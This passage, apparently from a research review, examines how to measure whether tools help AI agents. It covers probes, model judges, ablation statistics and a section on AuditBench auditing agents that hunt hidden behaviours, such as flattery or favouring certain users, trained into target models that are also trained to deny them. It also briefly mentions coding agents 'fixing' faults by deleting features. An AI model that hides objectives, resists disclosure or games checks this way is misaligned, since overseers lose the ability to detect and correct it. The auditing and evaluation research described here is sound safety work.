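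The errors included both unnecessary calls and missed ones. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 1,526 problems that it had solved ten times out of ten without it, while Llama-3.2-3B didn't use it on 1,559 problems that it had got wrong at least once. The standard for "necessary" is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool. A tool can also be necessary by this standard without being useful. For example, a model may be unreliable without a search tool but do no better with one if the search returns nothing relevant.

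In another test, the researchers asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether it needed a tool, then told it to solve the problem. The answers matched measured need poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. On the factual questions, three models scored between −0.04 and 0.19. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, answered "no" for all 817 questions, although it had failed at least once on 228 of them.

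Asking the question also changed what the models did. Qwen3-8B made a different choice about the calculator on 49.27% of the arithmetic problems when asked first, and it then acted against its own answer on only 2.12%. An agent with this question in its prompt would therefore nearly always do what it says, but it may use tools quite differently than it would without the question. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking in a copy of the conversation.

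### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activations can indicate whether it needs a tool more accurately than its words do. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations just before the model's reply whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task the model could solve alone and one it couldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time across six models. The models themselves were much less selective about calling tools. For example, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

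Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool prevented some unnecessary calls but also prevented necessary ones. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because the model kept writing that it would call a tool without ever making a valid request.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal, which was clearer for arithmetic than for factual questions. When they used it to force or block tool calls on problems not used to train the probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.58% to 9.42% on arithmetic and from 30.49% to 19.92% on factual questions. They conclude that most of the mismatch arises because models have an internal signal of when they need a tool but don't act on it.

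That conclusion depends on treating the probe's output as the model's belief. The researchers trained the probe to predict measured need, so it will use any helpful information in the activations, such as the length of a sum, which the model itself may not use. Any accurate probe would also make the fault appear to lie between belief and action, because its output would match need by design. A developer can still use the probe's output to decide when to offer a tool, whether or not it reflects what the model believes.

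### A judge for every call

Another option is to have a model judge rate each call. Iskandar and Gamez proposed two measures for this. The marginal tool utility of a call is the change in the agent's chance of success that comes from making it. For the *i*th call in a run:

Δᵢ = P(task solved | calls 1 to *i*) − P(task solved | calls 1 to *i* − 1)

If the agent repairing the date function has a 30% chance of success before it searches the code and a 70% chance afterwards, the search has a marginal utility of 0.4. Iskandar and Gamez count a call as useful if its marginal utility is above zero. Tool efficiency is the fraction of calls that are useful, so an agent with three useful calls out of six has an efficiency of 0.5.

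Estimating marginal utility by replay takes a lot of computation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with all tools available, restarting ten times from just before and ten times from just after each of the 204 calls would have required about 4,000 partial runs. Iskandar and Gamez instead asked GPT-5.4 to judge only whether each call's marginal utility was positive.

For each call, the judge received the trajectory before the call, the request, an excerpt of the result and the trajectory including the call. It labelled the call "positive" or "non-positive" and gave a confidence score and a short reason. The judge was prompted to answer "positive" only when the call clearly made success more likely, so "non-positive" covers harmful calls, calls that did nothing and calls whose benefit was unclear.

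The trajectories came from the experiment described earlier with system logs, developers' chat and an issue tracker. It used the 25 public tasks of the APEX-SWE Observability benchmark. The measures cover only calls to these three sources, not the agent's shell commands or edits. Iskandar and Gamez calculated a net score for each source by subtracting the number of non-positive calls from the number of positive ones.

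| Source | GPT-5.3-Codex: positive / non-positive | Net score | Gemini 3.1 Pro: positive / non-positive | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana/Loki (logs) | 52 / 27 | +25 | 26 / 21 | +5 |
| Mattermost (chat) | 7 / 42 | −35 | 3 / 20 | −17 |
| Plane (issue tracker) | 23 / 53 | −30 | 3 / 31 | −28 |

They then compared these scores with ablations, and concluded that the two agree.

| Sources available | Tasks solved by GPT-5.3-Codex | Tasks solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
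|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

### Do the ablations confirm the judge's verdicts?

The pattern fits, but 25 tasks are too few to establish differences of three or four tasks. If removing the logs had no real effect and three tasks changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction 25% of the time. For four tasks, the figure is 12.5%. The evidence is weaker if other tasks changed in the opposite direction. Iskandar and Gamez report that a second run of each set gave consistent totals, and both models did worse without the logs, which makes a real effect more likely, but every run used the same 25 tasks. The small differences after removing the chat and the tracker also can't show that those tools are useless.

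The ablations also didn't test each tool by itself. Iskandar and Gamez removed the chat and the tracker together, so one could have helped while the other did harm. They removed the logs only after removing both, so we don't know whether an agent that still had the chat and the tracker would do worse without the logs.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the judge is accurate. Iskandar and Gamez had predicted from their own debugging experience that the logs would help and the other two sources wouldn't. GPT-5.4's judgments may reflect the same assumption, in which case the model could have produced these net scores without detecting much about the individual calls.

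The net scores also ignore the size of each effect. Suppose the coding agent makes one search that raises its chance of success from 20% to 80%, then two more that change nothing. Together the searches add 60 percentage points, but the net score is −1 because only one of the three helped. Iskandar and Gamez treat a majority of useful calls as equivalent to a positive total utility, but this example shows that the two can differ. Plane's score of −30 could therefore come from 23 valuable calls and 53 harmless ones.

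Net scores also depend on how often the agent calls the tool. The logs scored +25 with GPT-5.3-Codex and +5 with Gemini, partly because Gemini called them less. Yet without the logs, Gemini lost four tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex lost three. The difference of one task means little, but a score of +25 doesn't mean a tool is five times as useful as one with +5.

A more basic difficulty is that the judge assesses whether a tool's result looks informative, not what would have happened without it. It often gave a positive label because a log contained the exact error message, but that message would look just as helpful if the agent had been about to open the right file anyway. In the image-agent study by Guo and colleagues, some calls judged to be genuine contributions were on tasks the model could already solve without tools. The judge may also undervalue useful calls, since it often marked calls down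 for returning nothing, and an empty result can help an agent by ruling out a wrong explanation.

The results for GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example. The judge rated 30 calls to the chat and the tracker as making success more likely, yet the agent solved no fewer tasks without those sources. The judge may have overrated those calls, the agent may have found the same information in the logs, or the test may have been too small to detect a loss.

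Tool efficiency needs similar care, because removing low-rated tools can raise it even if the agent uses the remaining tools no better. With GPT-5.3-Codex, average efficiency rose from 0.359 to 0.720 when only the logs remained, mostly because calls to the two sources with low ratings no longer counted. Across all the runs, the judge rated 66% of the agent's calls to the logs as useful when the other sources were available and 67% when they weren't. For Gemini, the figures were 55% and 53%.

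### What judges are good for

Model judges are more reliable when the record contains the answer. FaithDetector is also a model judge, and it does well because it compares a claim with the trajectory instead of estimating what would have happened in a different run. A judge can also find requests that contain errors, empty results and repeated searches. GPT-5.4 gave higher confidence scores to its non-positive verdicts than to its positive ones, perhaps because wasted calls are easier to see. Iskandar and Gamez caution that such confidence scores aren't very rigorous.

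A judge's results can also help a developer decide what to test. In these runs, the useful calls tended to come early and the others in the middle, when the agents were searching broadly through the chat and the tracker. A developer could limit those searches and rerun the tasks. The judge's short reasons may also help, since a source that keeps returning irrelevant material needs a different fix from one that the agent keeps querying incorrectly.

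A developer can check a judge's usefulness verdicts on a sample of calls before relying on them. Restarting the agent ten times from just before and ten times from just after each of 20 calls would take 400 partial runs, a tenth of what the full set would need. That is too few runs to measure small effects, but it could show whether the calls the judge rates as useful raise the agent's chance of success more than the others do.

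## Removing a tool and rerunning the tasks

An ablation runs the same tasks with and without a tool, so the developer doesn't need a model judge to guess how the missing run would have gone. But small mistakes in the setup can create differences unrelated to the tool, and chance alone can move the score by several percentage points.

### Setting up the comparison

The runs with and without the tool need the same model, scaffold and tasks, and the same limits on steps, tokens and time. The limit can change the result. For example, an agent might need 40 steps to make a repair with code search and 60 without it. Under a limit of 50 steps, the tool turns a failure into a success, while under a limit of 100 it only saves 20 steps. The developer should report the limit along with the result.

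Removing a tool also means removing every instruction that mentions it, or the agent may waste steps trying to call it. When Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a planning tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, they also deleted the instructions for using it, the reminder to write a plan before acting, and the copy of the plan that the scaffold had added to each later prompt.

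Some tools are hard to remove. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, has no setting that turns off its file-patching tool, so Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, could only tell the agent not to use it. In one set of logs they checked, the agent used the tool 344 times in the normal condition, and seven and four times in the two restricted conditions.

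The developer should also check that the tool works when it is present. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) tested a tool that lists every place where a project uses a given function. The tool returned one result instead of 14 until the software behind it had opened all the project's files, so an ablation run before then would have measured the value of a broken tool.

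Each run should start from a clean copy of the project. Yang, Yu and Desell discarded all files from the previous condition and erased the project's history so the agent couldn't look up the real repair. It also helps to run both conditions over the same few days, because the company that hosts a model can change the software behind it at any time, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

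### Repeating the runs and reporting the results

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't eliminate the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run with the wider search fixed the bug.

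The developer should therefore run each task several times in each condition, and choose the number of runs before seeing any results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run afterwards. But a few runs of a single task are not enough. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran three agents on two models on the same machine-learning task, 52 times each. When they compared only three runs of each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead 28–44% of the time.

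The developer should compare the success rates with and without the tool on each task, then average the differences. When estimating uncertainty, the developer should count each task, rather than each run, as one observation, because three runs on each of 100 tasks give less information about other tasks than one run on each of 300.

The result also depends on what counts as success. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested a check that stops coding agents from "fixing" a fault by deleting the feature that contains it. The tests covered 25 faulty code changes, with 125 runs per condition. Turning the check off lowered the repair rate by 14 to 21 percentage points for three Claude models, but hardly changed how often the fault disappeared. An evaluator who measured only whether the fault disappeared would have concluded that the check had almost no effect. The check also made each change 13–42% more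 expensive, so a developer deciding whether to keep it would need to weigh that expense against the higher repair rate.

Fan and colleagues' planning tool is a stronger example of why cost matters. Removing it raised the cost per task on SWE-bench Verified from $2.33 to $3.31 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $3.14 to $4.65 for Mistral-Medium-3.5, largely because the agents spent longer checking repairs they had already made. Success rates alone would not have revealed this benefit, because they rose slightly without the tool, from 65.8% to 67.8% for Nemotron and from 68.6% to 69.0% for Mistral. For the much smaller Nemotron-3 30B, removing the tool lowered its success rate from 25.2% to 13.6%.

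The report should also include the tasks that changed from failure to success, or from success to failure, when the tool was removed. In *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a study of code translation, removing one component left a measure of first-attempt success unchanged, even though 34 of the 100 cases had changed, 17 in each direction. To estimate how many such changes are due to chance, the developer can run the unchanged agent twice and calculate the share of tasks whose outcome differs, called the flip rate. If removing a tool changes about as many outcomes as rerunning the unchanged agent, there is little sign that the tool matters for particular tasks.

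### How large a difference chance can produce

Suppose the developer runs the unchanged agent twice on 500 tasks, and the outcome flips on 100 of them. Each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the net difference behaves like the sum of 100 independent coin tosses, each adding or subtracting one task. Each toss has a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of 100. The standard error is the square root of that, or 10 tasks, which is the typical size of the net difference between two runs of the same agent.

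If the agent solves 10 more of the 500 tasks (2 percentage points) in one run with a tool than in one run without it, the gain is only one standard error. A useless tool would produce a net change at least that large, in either direction, about 37% of the time. To pass the usual 5% significance threshold, the 100 flips would have to split at least 61 to 39, a net change of 22 tasks or 4.4 points.

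For a flip rate *f*, *n* tasks and *R* runs of each task in each condition, the standard error of the difference in success rates is:

√(*f* / (*n* × *R*))

The table applies this formula to a flip rate of 20%.

| Tasks | Runs of each task per condition | Standard error (percentage points) | Gain with an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 8.9 | 25 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.5 points |
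| 100 | 3 | 2.6 | 7.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 8 | 0.7 | 2.0 points |

Bjarnason and colleagues reach a similar answer from measured scores. A single run's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22% if tasks flip independently. They calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

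Flip rates vary between agents, so developers should measure the rate for their own agent. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, reports that 113 of 980 tasks flipped between identical runs of one model and 104 of 820 for another, about 12% in each case. At that rate, the standard error for one run per condition on 500 tasks is 1.5 points instead of 2.

The formula covers only chance variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Running 25 tasks a hundred times each would measure a tool's effect on those 25 very precisely, but those tasks might not resemble the developer's other work.

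### Do language servers help coding agents?

A language server is a program that analyses the structure of code, usually for a code editor. Given a function, it can find the definition and the places that use it. A text search returns every line that contains the name, including comments and unrelated functions with the same name. Many developers expect agents to benefit from a language server.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave two models language-server tools and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax-M2.1's score rose from 68.4% to 70.4%, and its average run shortened from 82 turns to 77. GLM-4.7's score rose from 66.2% to 67.6%, and its average run shortened from 97.3 turns to 94.4. The paper calls these consistent gains.

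MiniMax's gain is 10 tasks out of 500. If each score comes from one run per task and the flip rate is 20%, this equals the one-standard-error difference calculated above. The 20% is assumed rather than measured on these agents, but even at 12% the gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. Improvement in both models is somewhat better evidence, but their combined gain of 17 tasks in 1,000 is also well within the range of chance, with a standard error of about 14 at the assumed rate. The tools may well help a little, but these scores aren't enough to establish that they do.

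The drop in turns could matter even if success didn't change, but to judge it we would need to know how much the number of turns varies between identical runs. Song and colleagues also trained their own model further on examples that used the tools. It then used 17.5% fewer turns and 23.7% fewer input tokens, and solved 61.0% of tasks instead of 61.4%. They acknowledge that the extra training may account for some of these reductions.

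In Xu's editing tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less often with an added tool. It attempted six real bug fixes in requests, a small Python library, two or three times each. It succeeded in 83% of attempts with text search alone, 58% when Xu added a language server, and 75% when Xu told it to use the language server first.

These scores correspond to 10, 7 and 9 successes in 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the tool had no effect, a gap as large as 10 against 7 would still appear about 37% of the time. The same is true of MiniMax's gain. There is also no sign that the language server caused the failures. The agent either rewrote the code wrongly or made no edit, and never failed because it missed a place that needed changing. Xu calls the results preliminary.

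The two studies may therefore not disagree at all. If both effects are real, Xu's other experiments suggest several reasons why they could differ:

- **Tasks.** When a bug report named the function at fault, text search was enough, and Opus never chose the language server in 18 runs that offered both. Listing every use of a function was different. In hono, a web framework with common function names such as "stream", the language server raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 0.45 to 0.70. In a project with distinctive names, it made no difference.
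- **Models.** When finding the files to change, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 26% fewer tokens with the language server than with text search. Opus used 6% more and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 may resemble Haiku in this respect, but Xu didn't test them.
- **Result format.** Xu had Opus rename six functions that appeared in several files. It succeeded every time with text search, but in only 0.67 of runs with a language server that returned just file names and line numbers. Including the surrounding code raised this to 0.83 and cut the number of files the agent opened from 15.2 to 3.2 per run. One rename still failed because the old name also appeared in a comment, which a language server ignores by design.

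Song and colleagues' tools could also do more than Xu's, such as trace which functions call one another, and they reformatted the results before the agent saw them. A finding about one language-server tool may not apply to another.

### Specialised file tools or just a shell

Designers of coding agents disagree about whether a model needs separate tools for reading, searching and editing files when a shell can do all three. Yang, Yu and Desell recount that SWE-agent's developers found in 2024 that specialised tools added 10.7 points to the performance of their early scaffold. The later mini-SWE-agent has only a shell and solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified. Models had improved by then, so the 2024 result may be weak evidence about current agents.

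Fan and colleagues tested four models with a full set of tools and with only a shell. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which mostly involve working at a command line. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
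|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%*, $0.03 | 13.5%, $0.14 | 3.4%*, $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%*, $1.11 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%*, $1.72 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in success from the full set of tools.*

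Removing the tools hurt the smallest model badly, but it helped the largest Nemotron model solve 18 more tasks on SWE-bench and halved its cost. Fan and colleagues ran each task once per condition, but their significance test uses the number of outcomes that changed, so it doesn't need an assumed flip rate. A gain of 18 tasks is significant on this test only if fewer than about 70 outcomes changed. On Terminal-Bench, the same model gained five tasks and Mistral gained six, and neither gain is significant.

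The smallest model did worse with only a shell partly because it kept calling the tools that had been removed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, even though its prompt no longer described those tools. Fan and colleagues attribute the calls to patterns it learned in training. The low cost of its shell-only runs is therefore not a saving, since many of them stopped early. Mistral had a different problem on SWE-bench, where 32.8% of its shell-only runs ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools.

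The ablation also removed two safeguards tied to the file tools. Those tools made the agent read a file before changing it, and the scaffold automatically checked Python code after each edit made with them. Fan and colleagues say their results apply to the whole interface. A developer could give a shell-only agent the same automatic check, which might recover some of the lost success.

Yang, Yu and Desell tested agents in three setups: a single tool that runs Python and shell code, the agents' normal tools, and a shell with tools for reading files. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks, three times per task in each setup. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two setups.

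| Agent | Tasks | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Computation | 0.0 | −24.6%* |
| Codex CLI | Computation | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| Claude Code | SWE-bench | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| Codex CLI | SWE-bench | +0.3 | −19.9%* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

None of the changes in success is significant. With 100 tasks, three runs each and an assumed flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real loss of 3 points.

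The costs differ for reasons mostly unrelated to what each tool can do. On SWE-bench, Codex combined several operations in one script and kept the output short, which cut its longest results from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and produced 39.9% more output tokens. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it usually failed with at least one of the tool sets. On tasks it usually solved with all three, the cost rose only 4.1%. A developer whose agent rarely fails would therefore see a much smaller cost increase than 14.4%.

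### Removing a tool that the shell can imitate

Yang, Yu and Desell point out that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate shell commands, such as `cat` for reading a file, `grep` for searching text and `find` for finding files. The main exception is precise editing, which is awkward in a shell. This overlap helps explain why success changed so little. On SWE-bench, 74% of tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs with Claude Code, and 79% did with Codex.

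As in the earlier code search example, the score may stay the same because the agent searches through the shell instead, or because it never needed to search. The logs can help distinguish these cases. If the agent runs many more shell searches after losing the tool, it has probably found a substitute. To measure the value of searching itself, the developer would have to block both routes. Dividing credit between overlapping tools needs further runs with different combinations of tools, and Shapley values can summarise the results.

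Fan and colleagues' recall tool may be another case of overlap. Their scaffold shortens old tool results to save space, and the tool retrieves the full text. They compared agents with and without it in 32 settings. Success was higher with the tool in 15, lower in 14 and equal in three. Agents rarely called it, perhaps because they could read the file again.

Removing a tool can have a large effect even when the remaining tools can do the same work. Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench when it had only a shell, although the shell could do everything the file tools did. A small effect can also hide larger ones that offset each other. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a database tool's harmful operation nearly cancelled out the benefit of the information the tool revealed.

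### When the instructions don't suit the tool

GitHub's Copilot code review comments on possible problems in a proposed change to a project. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes what happened when the company replaced the agent's search and reading tools with `grep`, `glob` and `view`, which other Copilot products already used. The company expected an improvement, but in its own benchmarks reviews became more expensive and contained fewer useful comments.

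The logs showed that the agent guessed at file paths, read large amounts of code, found more things to search for and kept all of it in its context. The tools worked correctly, but their instructions came from a general coding assistant, which often needs to understand a whole area of a project before changing it. A reviewer usually has a narrower question, such as whether any code that calls a changed function relies on the function's old behaviour.

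GitHub rewrote the instructions to suit that job, telling the agent to start from the proposed change, narrow down the possible files with `grep` and `glob`, and open only the lines it needed. If a path was wrong, the agent had to search for the right one instead of guessing again. In production, reviews then cost about 20% less on average than in the control group, and any loss of quality was too small to stop the release.

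The benchmark result applied to the new tools with the instructions used in that test, and better instructions reversed it. A developer who had stopped after the benchmark would have blamed the tools. Better instructions might also help Xu's language server and any tool that does badly with a generic description.

GitHub attributes the saving to the way the agent worked, not to the tools alone. But it reports no test of the old tools with similarly focused instructions, which might have saved as much. Fully separating the two effects would require testing all four combinations of tools and instructions. GitHub also gives no sample sizes or error margins, so the 20% is a rough figure from one product. Similarly focused instructions brought no comparable improvement in the company's command-line assistant, which handles more varied requests.

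### The same kind of tool in different web agents

A web agent normally clicks and types like a human user. A tool can replace a series of these actions with one call, such as a product search in an online shop. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the benefits of tools depend on the model and on the framework, which supplies both the scaffold and the tools. They ran five models in three frameworks, with and without tools, on two sets of tasks in simulated websites.

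Hybrid-Agent uses tools written by people, which call the websites' own APIs. WALT uses tools written by GPT-5-mini, and SkillWeaver uses tools written by GPT-4o. Both sets of model-written tools package actions on the page. The table shows how many percentage points the tools added to each model's success rate, first on WebArena and then on VisualWebArena, which has more tasks that depend on images.

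| Model | Hybrid-Agent | WALT | SkillWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4, +3.4 | −2.0, −0.9 | −1.8, −3.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6, +8.2 | −0.2, +1.6 | +1.3, −1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4, +5.5 | +4.2, +7.1 | +2.1, +2.0 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | +16.5, +4.0 | +2.1, +0.8 | −2.4, −3.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3.1 | +14.6, +5.9 | +4.9, +2.5 | −0.7, −1.7 |

Tests of Hybrid-Agent alone would suggest that tools help web agents a great deal, while tests of GPT-5 in the other two frameworks would suggest that they do slight harm. Lou and colleagues propose that model-written tools help mainly when the model using them is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. To check this, they had different models write the tools. On a shop-management website in SkillWeaver, GPT-5-nano's success rose from 9.9% without tools to 12.1% with tools by GPT-4o and 17.6% with tools by GPT-5. GPT-5 itself scored 43.4%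 without tools and 44.5% with its own.

Many of the smaller differences could be noise. WebArena has 764 tasks in this study, so with one run per condition and an assumed flip rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.6 points. GPT-5's losses of 2.0 and 1.8 points there could be chance, but Hybrid-Agent's gains are far too large for that. The shop-management site has only 182 tasks and a standard error of 3.3 points, so GPT-5's gain from its own tools is weak evidence that they help, while GPT-5-nano's gain from them is harder to dismiss. The explanation also fits WALT better than SkillWeaver, which helps GPT-5-nano by only about 2 points.

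Removing WALT's tools changed the five models' WebArena scores by at most 4.9 points, and the largest changes were losses. The ablation was necessary because Lou and colleagues' logs alone would have made the tools look seriously harmful. Agents solved 56.3% of the tasks on which they called no tool, 43.6% of those with one tool and 32.1% of those with two or more. They probably called more tools on harder tasks, as in the earlier example of confounding.

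The form of help an agent receives also matters. Lou and colleagues rewrote SkillWeaver's tools as plain-language advice the agent could follow, adapt or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the advice than with the tools or with neither, but GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way. A stronger model may be able to use the knowledge in a tool even when the tool itself hinders it.

The tools also rarely made the agents more efficient. Token use generally rose in all three frameworks, and only WALT's agents needed fewer steps. WALT offers about eight tools per website, compared with 88 in SkillWeaver and 437 in Hybrid-Agent, whose agents spent extra steps finding and choosing among them. Many of SkillWeaver's tools went unused on every WebArena task.

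## Offering a tool that does not improve results: auditing agents

When an ablation shows no benefit from a tool, the reason is still unclear. The agent may have ignored the tool, used it badly or found nothing useful in its output, and each problem needs a different fix. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in an AI model. For example, an auditor might investigate whether a model slants its policy advice towards one country's interests.

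In early experiments, people did the auditing. According to *AuditBench*, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model in 2025, and three of four human teams found it. Such auditing games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) used agents instead. The researchers considered interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, key to winning the same game. Another of their agents found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. But with so few models to audit, it was hard to tell which tools would help in general.

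### How AuditBench compares tools

*AuditBench* contains 56 models to audit, called targets, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

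Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers taught the target the behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4. They then trained it not to confess, either by showing it evasive answers or with a stronger method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

The investigator, the agent that conducts the audit, runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a model judge checks whether any is right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target in each configuration, or 896 audits per configuration.

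| Tool | What it does | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | The investigator sends messages, adds instructions and continues conversations. | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there. | 34.5–35.0% |
| User sampling | The target writes a message as if it were the user. | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion | The target continues a piece of text outside any conversation. | 34.5–35.0% |
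| Prefilling with an auxiliary model | A second model writes 20 or 100 inputs for prefilling, and the investigator sees all the results. | 51.6% |
| User sampling with an auxiliary model | The same, for user sampling. | 53.2% |
| Text completion with an auxiliary model | The same, for text completion. | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, has already had with the target. | 30.9% |
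| Honesty steering | The investigator sees an extra reply, produced while software shifts the target's activations towards a pattern associated with honesty. | 22.3% |

Four more tools use the target's activations. Prefill steering works like honesty steering, but with a pattern associated with confessing. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into recognisable concepts and lists the most active ones. The logit lens shows which words score highest partway through the target's calculations. An activation oracle is a separate model that describes the activations in ordinary language.

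On these 56 targets, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of at most 2.3 percentage points, so the results with the simple sampling tools are indistinguishable from those with chat alone. The gains with an auxiliary model and the loss with honesty steering are far too large to be chance, while the loss with Petri is about two standard errors.

Averaged over all targets, the five tools that use activations did about as well as chat alone, but honesty steering lowered this average. The published figures imply that the other four tools averaged about 3 points better than chat alone, which could be a small real benefit or chance.

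### Tools that help with some targets and not others

The averages combine targets with very different results. When the target had learned its behaviour from documents, text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in 86.6% of audits with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger kind, KTO. But when the target had learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

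This pattern makes sense for text completion, because a target trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. One trained only on conversations has no such documents to draw on.

The five tools that use activations also did best on the easiest targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained with KTO, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points when the targets were taught from documents and by 3.8 points when they were taught from conversations.

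One of the easier targets was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool helped because it listed concepts such as AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy. Overall, though, the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of target.

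Someone who saw only this example would overestimate the tool. If the sparse autoencoder had no effect, nine successes in 32 audits would still split at least this unevenly about 1.5% of the time, so chance alone could produce some splits like this among AuditBench's 672 combinations of target and tool. The sequence of events in the audits makes a real effect more likely here. But this target was one of 12 that the researchers used to tune their tools, and the sparse autoencoder wasn't the best tool for it. The activation oracle led to success in 14 of 16 audits, and prefilling and text completion with an auxiliary model each led to success in 15.

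The results were the opposite for the target that favours Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that use activations helped, but user sampling with an auxiliary model led to success in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. When the target wrote the user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies.

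A tool that lowers the average can still be worth keeping for some audits. Petri's transcripts raised detection from 17 to 41 of 64 audits for a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 of 64 for a strong concern for animal welfare.

### Why useful output may not help an agent

AuditBench also tested each tool without an investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received all of a tool's output on fixed inputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses, which were scored in the same way as the investigator's. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw one output at a time along with the true behaviour, and judged whether the output revealed the behaviour or would put an auditor on the right track. AuditBench then counted the targets for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs passed.

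Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the investigator. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It arises partly because the tests leave out some of the investigator's work. The text-completion test always collects 50 continuations of the word "Dear", but an investigator has to decide whether to use the tool and what text to give it. The test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reveals the answer to the grader, which makes clues much easier to recognise.

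The standalone tests for the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle also differ from a real audit because they use activations from a single prompt, "What is your goal?" In a real audit, the investigator must sort through results from 50 prompts. A standalone score therefore does not directly measure how useful the same output would be to an agent.

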